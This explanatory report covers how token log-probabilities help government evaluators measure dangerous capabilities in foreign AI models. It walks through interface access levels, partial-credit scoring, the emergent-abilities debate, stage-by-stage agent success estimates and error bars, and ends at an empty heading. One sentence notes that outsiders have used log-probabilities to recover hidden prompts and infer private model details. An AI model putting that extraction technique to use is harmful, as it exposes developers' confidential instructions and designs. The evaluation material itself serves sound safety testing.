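# Token probabilities as evidence of what a foreign AI model can do

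## What token probabilities are and when a foreign evaluator can see them

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before it writes each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most users see only the resulting text, but some interfaces also return the probabilities, usually as logarithms. These provide information that the text doesn't, such as how close the model came to a different answer or how often it would repeat the same answer if asked again.

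Government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute can use that information when they test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Some of the models that concern them come from other countries, and a foreign developer may have no duty to help and may have reasons to mislead. The evaluator has to work with whatever the developer publishes, sells or agrees to show, and judge how far to believe it.

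### From text to probabilities and back to text

Almost all modern language models handle a prompt in the same way. The model processes the tokens so far and produces a list of scores, called logits, with one logit for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it with a temperature T, where zᵢ is the logit of token i:

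P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

Temperature (T) changes how much of the probability goes to the most likely token. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At T = 2 they become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. As T falls towards zero, the probability of token A approaches 1.

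A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of a probability. In the example, the logprobs at temperature 1 are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. They differ from each other by the same amounts as the logits, because each logprob is its logit minus the same number (here 2.408). Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would therefore give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Someone who has all the logprobs knows the logits up to an added constant.

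To write text, the server draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logprob is the sum of their logprobs. If the example's probabilities were the same at two successive steps, the reply "AA" would have a probability of about 0.44 and a logprob of about −0.82.

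A server can sample tokens with probabilities that differ from the model's own. Chauvin and colleagues define logprobs as the logarithms of the token probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature the server uses for sampling. A server that follows this convention and samples at T = 0.5 will emit token A about 87% of the time while reporting a probability of 0.665 for it. The reported figure is correct for temperature 1, but an evaluator who takes it as the sampling rate will misjudge how the deployed system behaves.

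Many servers also cut off the tail of the distribution. Under nucleus sampling, the server draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up a given share of the probability. OpenAI's interface sets this share with the parameter top_p. With a share of 0.9, the server would keep A and B, which sum to 0.910, and C would never appear in sampled text, although the model gives it 9%. A participant in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that OpenAI had earlier rejected every value except 0.98 for some of its models. If that is right, sampled text from those models left out the least likely tokens at each step, which together held roughly 2% of the probability. This matters to anyone looking for rare behaviour.

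Token probabilities also vary between identical queries. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the logprob of a given token fluctuated around an average. They attribute this to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch, and to differences between the machines that handle successive requests. A small discrepancy between two identical queries is therefore not evidence of tampering.

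### What an interface can reveal

Interfaces differ in how much of this calculation they expose. The table uses the running example at temperature 1, in the case where the server draws token B.

| Interface | What comes back | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | B | Every probability |
| Probability of each sampled token | B, 0.245 | How the other 0.755 divides among A and C |
| Top-k report, with k = 2 | A, 0.665; B, 0.245 | Every token below second place |
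| Text scoring | 0.090, if the evaluator submits C | Any token the evaluator does not submit |
| Full logit vector | 2, 1, 0 | Nothing about this step |

A top-k report returns the k most likely tokens at each position with their logprobs. No omitted token can be more likely than the last one listed, so the lowest listed logprob is an upper bound for the rest. When a token drops out of a report, Chauvin and colleagues fill the gap with this bound. If the vocabulary had only three tokens and the report listed two, subtracting their probabilities from 1 would give the third exactly. In a real vocabulary, the remainder is spread over thousands of tokens, and a report with k below 50 doesn't show the probability of a correct answer ranked fiftieth.

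Text scoring removes that limit. The evaluator supplies both the prompt and the continuation, and the server returns the continuation's probability, however unlikely the model is to write it. This suits a test with a known right answer. Unlike a top-k report, text scoring can't show alternatives the evaluator didn't think of, but with enough queries it can recover any probability the evaluator asks for. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, describes a logprobs option that covers only tokens the model itself has written, and a top-k report with k of up to 20.

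### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, including logprobs and logits. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including its internal activations and the gradients used in training, and the ability to change its internal states. Text alone is therefore black-box access, and every other row of the table is grey-box.

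These terms describe how much of a model's output and workings someone can see, not their official status. An ordinary customer has some grey-box access if the provider returns top-k probabilities, while an official evaluator with a contract may see only text.

Charnock and colleagues then define three access levels, which combine depth of access with the information a company discloses. AL1 pairs black-box access with minimal information, AL2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 pairs white-box access with comprehensive information. In their scheme, a company would disclose sampling parameters only at the "substantial" level, and without those an evaluator cannot work out how the reported probabilities relate to the text that users receive. An outside evaluator who has public top-k probabilities but not the sampling parameters therefore falls between AL1 and AL2.

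The levels are meant to clarify a vague requirement. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks its signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, and allows this to mean best practice, the state of the art or other, more innovative processes. The Code does not say what each standard requires, so Charnock and colleagues propose matching them to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If they are right, a developer could meet the "best practice" standard without showing any logprobs. The requirement also applies only to signatories, so an evaluator outside the EU, or one dealing with a developer that has not signed, cannot rely on it.

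What a foreign evaluator can see depends on whether the rival has published the model's weights, offers only a public interface, or has agreed to give more access.

### When the rival publishes the weights

The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model. An evaluator who downloads them has white-box access and can compute the logits, and so the whole table above, on hardware in their own country. The rival cannot alter the probabilities, limit the number of queries or see which questions the evaluator asks. CAISI had this option in 2025 when it evaluated R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had put their weights online.

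The equipment needed to record logprobs can be modest. Chauvin and colleagues, who work in France, downloaded five small open-weight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, including one from the Chinese Qwen family, and made 290 slightly altered copies. They ran all of them on machines with two graphics processors each and recorded the logprobs of the first output token 10,000 times for each prompt. A frontier model needs far more hardware, but the calculation is the same.

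Probabilities computed from a published weights file may not describe the service that the rival or anyone else runs under the same name, because that service may use a compressed version, a hidden system prompt or later training. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. These differences don't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what the weights can do, but one who wants to know what a deployed product does still has to query it.

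### When there is only a public interface

If the weights are secret, the evaluator usually uses the model as an ordinary customer, through the developer's application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts and receive replies. Most third-party AI assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

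In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tested how many public interfaces return logprobs by sending a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway that resells access to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. Fireworks AI and Azure returned them for the five most likely tokens, xAI for the top eight, and the other providers for the top 20. The 164 endpoints included every available xAI model, several OpenAI models, and many open-weight models from families such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. An evaluator with enough hardware could have computed the logprobs for the open-weight models itself.

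The count is now old, and the two largest American developers on which there is later evidence have since restricted access to logprobs from their best models. OpenAI ties logprobs to a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much hidden reasoning the model does before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in October 2026, tells developers to remove every logprob parameter from a request unless the effort is "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that value, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable of the GPT-6 family, do not. OpenAI therefore does not refuse logprobs for all reasoning models, although participants in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* describe that as its practice since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Under the current rule, an evaluator gets only text from Astra and can see probabilities from some other models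 only with their reasoning switched off, which changes what the test measures.

Even a permitted request may fail. In the GPT 5.2 thread, one user tried four OpenAI models with various settings and got the logprob of the sampled token from each, but requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error on three of them. Another user later found that GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini still failed. These users' reports concern older models, but they suggest that an evaluator should test an interface before designing a study around its documentation.

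Google promoted logprobs and later withdrew them from newer Gemini models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced the feature for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform in July 2025. Users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests that had previously worked now returned an error. In August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, whether this was a fault. A reply said it was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the Vertex thread had reported losing them there too.

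The evidence for other developers dates from 2025. Chauvin and colleagues tracked logprobs from one endpoint on DeepSeek's own servers that August and September, and they also tracked logprobs from xAI. The model families they name do not include Anthropic's. Google's reversal is reason enough to recheck this evidence before relying on it.

Developers have a commercial motive to withhold token probabilities, because outsiders have used them to recover hidden prompts and to infer private details of a model's design, such as its internal width. Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason for the restriction, so the motive in each case is an inference.

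A public interface can also change in smaller ways without warning. On 24 September 2025, within a single hour, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for requests made through OpenRouter. Chauvin and colleagues noticed the change because their method reads the logprobs of a single token, so the new minimum made each reading more expensive.

Access to token probabilities is therefore unequal between countries. An American evaluator can compute every probability from an open-weight Qwen or DeepSeek model on their own hardware, while a Chinese evaluator of GPT-6 Astra receives only text.

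### When the two sides negotiate an interface

A developer can also give an evaluator more access than it sells to the public while keeping the weights on its own servers. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access. They suggest that a company might offer logprobs, full logits, control over how the server samples, and a version of the model without its safety training. They argue that logprobs let an evaluator estimate performance directly, whereas black-box testing has to rely on repeated sampling. They think companies can contain the risk of leaks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of what each evaluator did.

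Their proposals assume a company that wants the evaluation to succeed, but even such companies have given evaluators limited access. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet the external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Brundage and colleagues add that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Developers would probably resist a rival state's evaluator more on each of these points, since their secrets would pass to a competitor's government.

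More detailed token probabilities are also no more trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. The lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Even an evaluator with access to all of a foreign developer's logits would be reading numbers that the developer could have changed on its server.

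## Partial credit for answers the model almost gets right

Most capability tests mark each answer right or wrong. If a test is hard enough, several models get every question wrong, and the marks don't show which came closest. An evaluator of a rival's model needs to know this, because a near miss can become a success with a better prompt, more attempts or further training. Token probabilities allow finer grading.

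### How a product of probabilities separates two failures

Because token probabilities multiply, a small difference at each token becomes a large relative difference over a long answer. Suppose a question has a single correct answer, 20 tokens long, and is graded by exact match, which gives one mark if all 20 tokens match and zero otherwise. If model X gives each correct token a probability of 0.7 and model Y gives each 0.8, model X writes the whole answer with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, and model Y with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 0.0115.

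Suppose the evaluator draws 50 samples from each model. Model X has a 96% chance of failing every time, and model Y has a 56% chance, so the most likely result (54%) is that both score zero, even though Y is 14 times as likely as X to succeed on any one attempt. A user who made 300 attempts and could check the answers automatically would have a 97% chance of at least one success with Y and a 21% chance with X.

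An interface with text scoring shows the difference with one query to each model. The answer's logprob is −7.13 under X and −4.46 under Y, and the gap of 2.67 is the natural logarithm of 14.4. The same calculation for other per-token probabilities shows how abruptly sampled results can change:

| Probability of each correct token | Chance that all 20 are correct | Chance of at least one success in 50 samples |
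|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00004 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.0008 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0115 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 99.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | over 99.9% |

In real answers, the probability varies from token to token. A model might give 18 of the tokens 0.99 each and the other two only 0.03 each, which also comes to about 0.0008 for the whole answer. That model writes the routine parts reliably but lacks two specific facts, whereas model X gives every token a moderate probability. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by reading the individual token probabilities. The model that lacks two facts may be more worrying, because a user could look them up.

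### The graded scores and what they need

The logprob of the correct answer, used above, is one of three common graded scores. Computing it requires text scoring or the full logits. Some interfaces, such as OpenAI's, report probabilities only for tokens the model has written. These probabilities are a poor substitute because, after the model's first wrong token, they describe how it would continue a wrong answer. If the interface lets the evaluator supply the beginning of the reply, the evaluator can rebuild the score one token at a time, but a 20-token answer then takes 20 queries, and each correct token has to appear in the top-k report.

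Multiple-choice questions are easier because the model answers with one letter. A top-k report on that single token usually includes all the options, so the evaluator can read off the probability of the correct one.

The Brier score also depends on how the model divides its probability among the wrong options. For each question, the evaluator subtracts 1 from the probability the model gave the correct option and 0 from each of the others, squares the results and adds them up. The score for a test is the average over its questions, and lower is better. If B is correct and the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, right-or-wrong marking gives it zero because A has the highest probability. Its Brier score is 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.70, slightly better than the 0.75 it would get by giving every option 0.25.

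| Score | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Text |
| Token edit distance (how many tokens must change to make the answer correct) | Text |
| Logprob of the correct answer | Text scoring or full logits |
| Probability of the correct option | Top-k report that includes that option |
| Brier score | Top-k report that includes every option |

Token edit distance gives partial credit without using probabilities. If a mistake in one token did not affect the next, Model X would get about 6 of the 20 tokens wrong and Model Y about 4. But in most text a mistake does change what follows, and the number of wrong tokens is a crude measure of how wrong an answer is. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, revised August 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. It counts this as an error of one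 token, although the answer is off by 7,000.

### Whether near-misses predict the next model

If graded scores rise steadily from one model to the next, an evaluator can use them to forecast when a rival's models will acquire a dangerous ability. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the scores rise this steadily. The studies from before 2025 used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers are more dated than their arguments.

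In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They held that no one could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Berti and colleagues cite a well-known example, three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion 8%, and one with 175 billion 80%.

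In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from researchers' choice of score. Suppose the probability of each correct token, p, rises smoothly as models grow. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is then roughly p to the power L, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, as in the table of 20-token answers. This formula assumes that tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that they are not, but found that the formula matched the shape of the published curves.

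They tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, by asking for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped at the largest size when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual. They also wrote more test questions to measure very low success rates, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They then examined jumps that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of those jumps appeared under two scores, exact match and right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps on several tasks disappeared when they replaced right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score.

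Berti and colleagues find this less conclusive than it looks. The graph that shows small models improving smoothly has a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise in accuracy from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They also list tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where Wei and colleagues had already found a sharp jump even with partial-credit scoring.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, posed a more direct challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch and tested them on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. They compared the models by pre-training loss, the average surprisal per token on the training text, which falls as a model learns. On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On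 the other four, which contained examination questions and mathematical word problems, models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.11 for each correct token.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two examination sets, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score. The turning point remained. The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but they explain that this was not progress, because a model can improve its score without using the question. On a test where the four letters are correct equally often, a model that always answers A with certainty scores 1.5, and one that always gives each letter a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75. They argue that the LaMDA results have the same flaw, since only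 the largest model did better than chance on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted. This argument relies on their guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the score.

Another objection is that small networks cannot do some tasks at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers, and presents this as a strong counterargument to the mirage view. The result shows that some jumps in ability are real, but evaluators of frontier models rarely know which dangerous abilities, if any, have a similar requirement.

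Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, proposed instead that chance in the training process decides whether a given model learns an ability, and that increasing a model's size changes the odds. Testing this required many training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Running that many with large models would have cost too much, so they took two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the final layers to random values, and retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions.

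When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to 0%. At 10% they split into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at 25% (the level of guessing) or above. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around the level of guessing or better. The larger model reached that level with fewer questions. The surprisal of the correct answers also fell into two groups at 10%, so right-or-wrong marking did not cause the split. A statistical test gave a probability below 0.001 that a single group would look so divided. The models' loss on their training text formed one smooth group and did not reveal the split.

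Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small models trained from scratch to add long numbers, using 200 random starts at each size. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A rival's released model is therefore only one of the possible results of training its design. The rival may have trained others, or may train the same design again and get a different result. However, this evidence comes only from small models and from retraining used in place of full training.

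The dispute is still open in 2026, though the positions have moved closer. Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. They cite two studies with different results. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found sharp transitions in how much models memorised, even when they measured it by loss. Sun and Wang (2025) examined public results for more than 5,000 models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any. These findings are compatible, because an average over thousands of models can change gradually even if each training run either produces a skill or doesn't.

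An evaluator should therefore give more weight to a rise in graded scores than to the lack of one. If the probability of correct answers rises from one of a rival's models to the next, success may be near, even while the test score is zero. A probability that stays at the level of guessing is weak evidence of safety, because the models that Du and colleagues trained were also at that level just before they began to improve. An outsider also can't check how close a rival's model is to Du and colleagues' loss threshold of 2.2. They warn that the loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens, so the figures for models trained on different text aren't comparable.

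### Where the score misleads

#### Many correct wordings

The probability of an answer is the probability of one exact string. A model's true chance of success is the sum over every string that a competent judge would accept, so the score for a single reference answer can only understate it, often by a lot. For example, a model might always give a correct explanation but be equally likely to use either of two synonyms in ten places. It can write 1,024 correct versions, each with a probability of about 0.001. Scored against any one of them, it does hardly better than model X, which fails more than 99.9% of the time.

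The error can also reverse the ranking of two models. One model might give the reference wording a probability of 0.10 and other correct wordings almost nothing, while a second gives the reference 0.02 and other correct wordings 0.45 in total. The first model's reference score is five times higher, although the second model answers correctly nearly five times as often.

The simplest remedy is to ask only questions with a single acceptable answer, such as a number, a name or an option letter, and to specify its form. This excludes many of the tasks that worry evaluators, because a working exploit or a laboratory protocol has many valid versions. Evaluators can also score several wordings and add their probabilities, which raises the estimate but still leaves it a lower bound. For open-ended work, they have to sample complete answers and have a person or a program judge them.

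Written reasoning raises the same problem, because a model that works through a calculation before answering can reach the right result by many routes. Its chance of success is the probability it gives the correct answer at the end, averaged over those routes. An evaluator who scores the answer directly after the question measures what the model can do without reasoning. The evaluator can get a better estimate by sampling several pieces of reasoning, scoring the correct answer after each and averaging the results, but this requires an interface that reports probabilities while reasoning is switched on.

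#### Tokenisation

Developers divide text into tokens differently, which makes some comparisons between models meaningless. Suppose the correct answer is 9724. One model treats it as a single token with a probability of 0.24, and another splits it into four tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. Both models are equally likely to give the correct answer, since 0.7⁴ is also 0.24. But the average logprob per token is −1.43 for the first model and −0.36 for the second, so an evaluator who compares averages would conclude that the second is much better. It is safer to compare the total logprob of the whole answer.

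The letter B with a space before it is often a different token from B without one, and a model may split its probability between them. An evaluator who looks up only one of the two will then underestimate the probability the model gives to B.

#### Answer format

A low score can mean that the model can't identify the right answer or that it doesn't answer in the expected form. Suppose the option letters A to D have probabilities of 0.02, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.90 is on words that might begin a sentence. If B is correct, its probability of 0.06 is far below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. But B has 60% of the probability on the four letters, so the model seems to favour the right answer. Reporting both figures lets readers distinguish the model's ability to identify the answer from its use of the expected format.

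Answer format explains part of the evidence on sudden jumps. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the models that scored near 0% on MMLU failed to produce a valid option letter. Many models in the higher-scoring group had learned to answer in the right format but still did no better than guessing. The split between the two groups therefore shows that models can learn a format abruptly, but it is weaker evidence about the knowledge MMLU is supposed to test.

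Looking only at the correct option is the opposite mistake. As Du and colleagues point out, a model that is learning the general style of examination answers may give more probability to correct and incorrect options alike. A rise in the log probability of correct answers counts as progress on the task only if it is a rise relative to the incorrect ones.

#### Memorised answers

A model that has seen a test in training can give the reference answer a high probability without being able to solve the problem. Exact-match tests have the same weakness, but an evaluator can use the probabilities to check for it by rewording the reference answer, or by changing the numbers in the question and scoring the new correct answer. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01 when only the numbers change, the model probably memorised the original.

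New, unpublished questions avoid the problem at first. But text scoring, unlike ordinary testing, requires the evaluator to send the correct answer along with the question. If the rival runs the server, its logs will then contain both, and its developers could train the next model on them. If the test concerns weapons or computer intrusions, the reference answers may be secret, in which case the evaluator can't use text scoring on a foreign server.

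### Tasks done in steps

The abilities that most concern governments often involve dozens of actions, such as searching a network or writing, running and correcting a program. An AI agent, which is a language model connected to tools, carries out these actions by alternating between writing text and reading the results the tools return. No single string counts as the answer, so the evaluator has to give partial credit for completed steps instead.

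In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to do this. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) explained both methods and tested their accuracy in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

The milestone method divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent many times at each stage, with the earlier stages already done, and records how often it completes that stage. Multiplying these rates gives the estimated chance of finishing the whole task. If an agent completes each of four stages 30% of the time, the estimate is 0.0081, or about 1 in 120. An evaluator running the whole task would need about 120 attempts on average to see one success, whereas a few dozen runs at each stage are enough for a rough estimate. The method requires only the model's text output and control over the starting point,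 so it also works when token probabilities are unavailable.

Estimating a model's chance of success stage by stage can give results that sound very precise. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines "Implement paper", a four-stage task from the original study. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every stage. From these 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task. Forty failures at the complete task would have given a limit of about 1 in 12 by the same kind of calculation.

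The stronger figure assumes that the stages' success rates can be multiplied, and it also depends on the prior, the starting belief about those rates. Phuong and colleagues treated every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely for each stage. For four stages, this already implies an average overall success rate of 1 in 16 before anyone has run the agent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* stresses that such a limit describes what someone with that prior should believe, and does not guarantee how rarely the method would be wrong for a given true success rate. The limit also applies to a single attempt, so if the true rate were 1 in 2,700, a user who made 2,700 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

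Højmark and colleagues checked the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so they could compare the estimate with the real success rate. Most of the tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps. They ran each complete task 100 times and each stage 100 times, using GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5-turbo for easier tasks. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent got every stage right in the prescribed order, the real rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for one task. When they counted every run that ended with the correct answer, the real rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

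Milestone estimates can be too low for the same reason as estimates based on one of many correct wordings. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the chance of success along one route, but the true chance is the sum over all routes. An agent can do the stages in a different order, skip one, or get an intermediate result wrong and still finish correctly. If it succeeds by the prescribed route in 5% of runs and by two other routes in 5% and 10%, it completes the task in 20% of runs, four times the milestone estimate. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend closely on each other, which should have favoured the method. They expect a larger error on work such as debugging a big program, which has many reasonable starting points.

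The prepared starting points can introduce another error. In the original study, a person wrote the solution to the earlier stages, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that the resulting state may differ from any the agent would reach by itself. A tidy human solution might make the next stage easier, or the agent might do worse because it didn't choose the approach. Højmark and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by starting each stage from the agent's own successful runs, so this error is unlikely to explain the gap they found.

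When an agent can't complete even one of the stages, Phuong and colleagues use a method called expert best-of-N. At each step the model writes N possible continuations, and the evaluator ranks them by the total probability the model gave each one. This ranking requires logprobs. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first continuation that seems to make progress. If it is number i on the list, the method assigns that step a success probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), then multiplies the values for all the steps. Choosing the first, third and first continuations in a three-step task gives 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or 1 in 48.

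This formula never gives a step a probability above one half. If almost any continuation would work, the true probability is close to 1, but the formula gives 1/2 even when the expert's choice is first on the list. Over ten such steps, the estimate falls to 1 in 1,024 for a task that the agent would nearly always complete. Højmark and colleagues found in their tests that the estimates were consistently too low and had little relation to the real success rates. They judged the method unreliable for decisions about safety, where an underestimate could lead an evaluator to judge a dangerous model harmless.

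## Getting the same precision from fewer queries

Partial credit matters most when a model fails almost every question. When it gets a fair share right, token probabilities help in a different way, by removing the randomness of sampling from the score. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6, an evaluator who samples one answer records either 1 or 0 and might record the other on a second try, while one who reads the probability records 0.6 both times.

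A foreign evaluator has good reason to limit its queries, because each new question costs money and shows the rival a little more of the test. Charnock and colleagues also warn that limits on how fast customers can send queries may prevent statistically significant results.

### How much of the error is chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The evaluator wants to know the model's average score over the larger set, and the test gives an estimate of it. Miller writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the average score the model would get if it answered that question many times, and εᵢ is the random deviation on one occasion. For a test of n questions, the variance of the overall score is then

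Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. E[σ²] is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over the questions. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is roughly how far the test score typically lies from the true average.

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, xᵢ is the probability pᵢ of a correct answer, and the variance of repeated answers is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). An evaluator who reads pᵢ from the interface removes the second term. The first term remains because a different sample of questions would give a different average.

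For example, a test might have 500 questions whose success probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped with an average of 0.5, and about 41% of the questions have a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9. Its variance, Var(x), is 0.125. The average of p² is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so the average of p(1 − p) is 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125. With one sampled answer per question, the standard error is √(0.25/500) = 0.0224. With exact probabilities, it is √(0.125/500) = 0.0158. This reduces the 95% margin of error from 4.4 percentage points to 3.1. An evaluator who sampled one answer per question would need 1,000 questions to get the same precision.

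Sampling each question several times also reduces the second term, but more slowly:

| Method | Queries | Standard error if the 500 questions are a sample | Standard error for these 500 questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 answer per question | 500 | 0.0224 | 0.0158 |
| 4 answers per question | 2,000 | 0.0177 | 0.0079 |
| 16 answers per question | 8,000 | 0.0163 | 0.0040 |
| 100 answers per question | 50,000 | 0.0159 | 0.0016 |
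| Exact probabilities | 500 | 0.0158 | 0 |

The last column applies when the evaluator cares only about these particular questions, as would be the case if a rule restricted any model that scored above 60% on a named test. Differences between questions then cause no error, and exact probabilities would give the model's expected score precisely. In practice a little error remains because the reported probabilities vary slightly between identical queries.

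Most claims about a rival's model cover many more cases than a benchmark does. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) makes this point about capability claims in general, and proves that measuring a model's success rate in m unrelated settings, each to within ε, can require on the order of m/ε² samples. For ten settings and a precision of one percentage point, that is around 100,000 samples. The proof uses a model that gets a single question in each setting and answers it at random, with a success rate slightly above or below one half. An evaluator who could read this model's answer probabilities would need only one query per setting.

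Probabilities don't help with Wu and colleagues' other main result, which concerns claims that a model is right in every case. A model can make all its errors on a small group of questions that the evaluator never asks. They show that for some kinds of task, no test can reliably tell such a model from a perfect one unless the number of queries grows exponentially with the length of the question.

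#### When the saving is large

The saving depends on how consistent the model is. If the probabilities follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, chance accounts for (a + b)/(a + b + 1) of the variance. This share is one half in the example above and two thirds when the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the case Miller works through. For Beta(0.1, 0.1), where the model almost always gives the same answer to a given question, it is one sixth.

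The saving is larger when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question, which cancels much of the variation in difficulty. The randomness in each model's answers does not cancel, so it makes up more of the remaining error. If both models have the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution and their probabilities have a correlation of 0.9, as successive versions of one model might, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 0.0235 with one sampled answer per question and 0.0071 with exact probabilities. Matching the second figure with one sampled answer per question would take 5,500 questions. Logprobs are therefore very useful for checking whether a rival's latest release is slightly better than the last.

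#### Errors that probabilities do not remove

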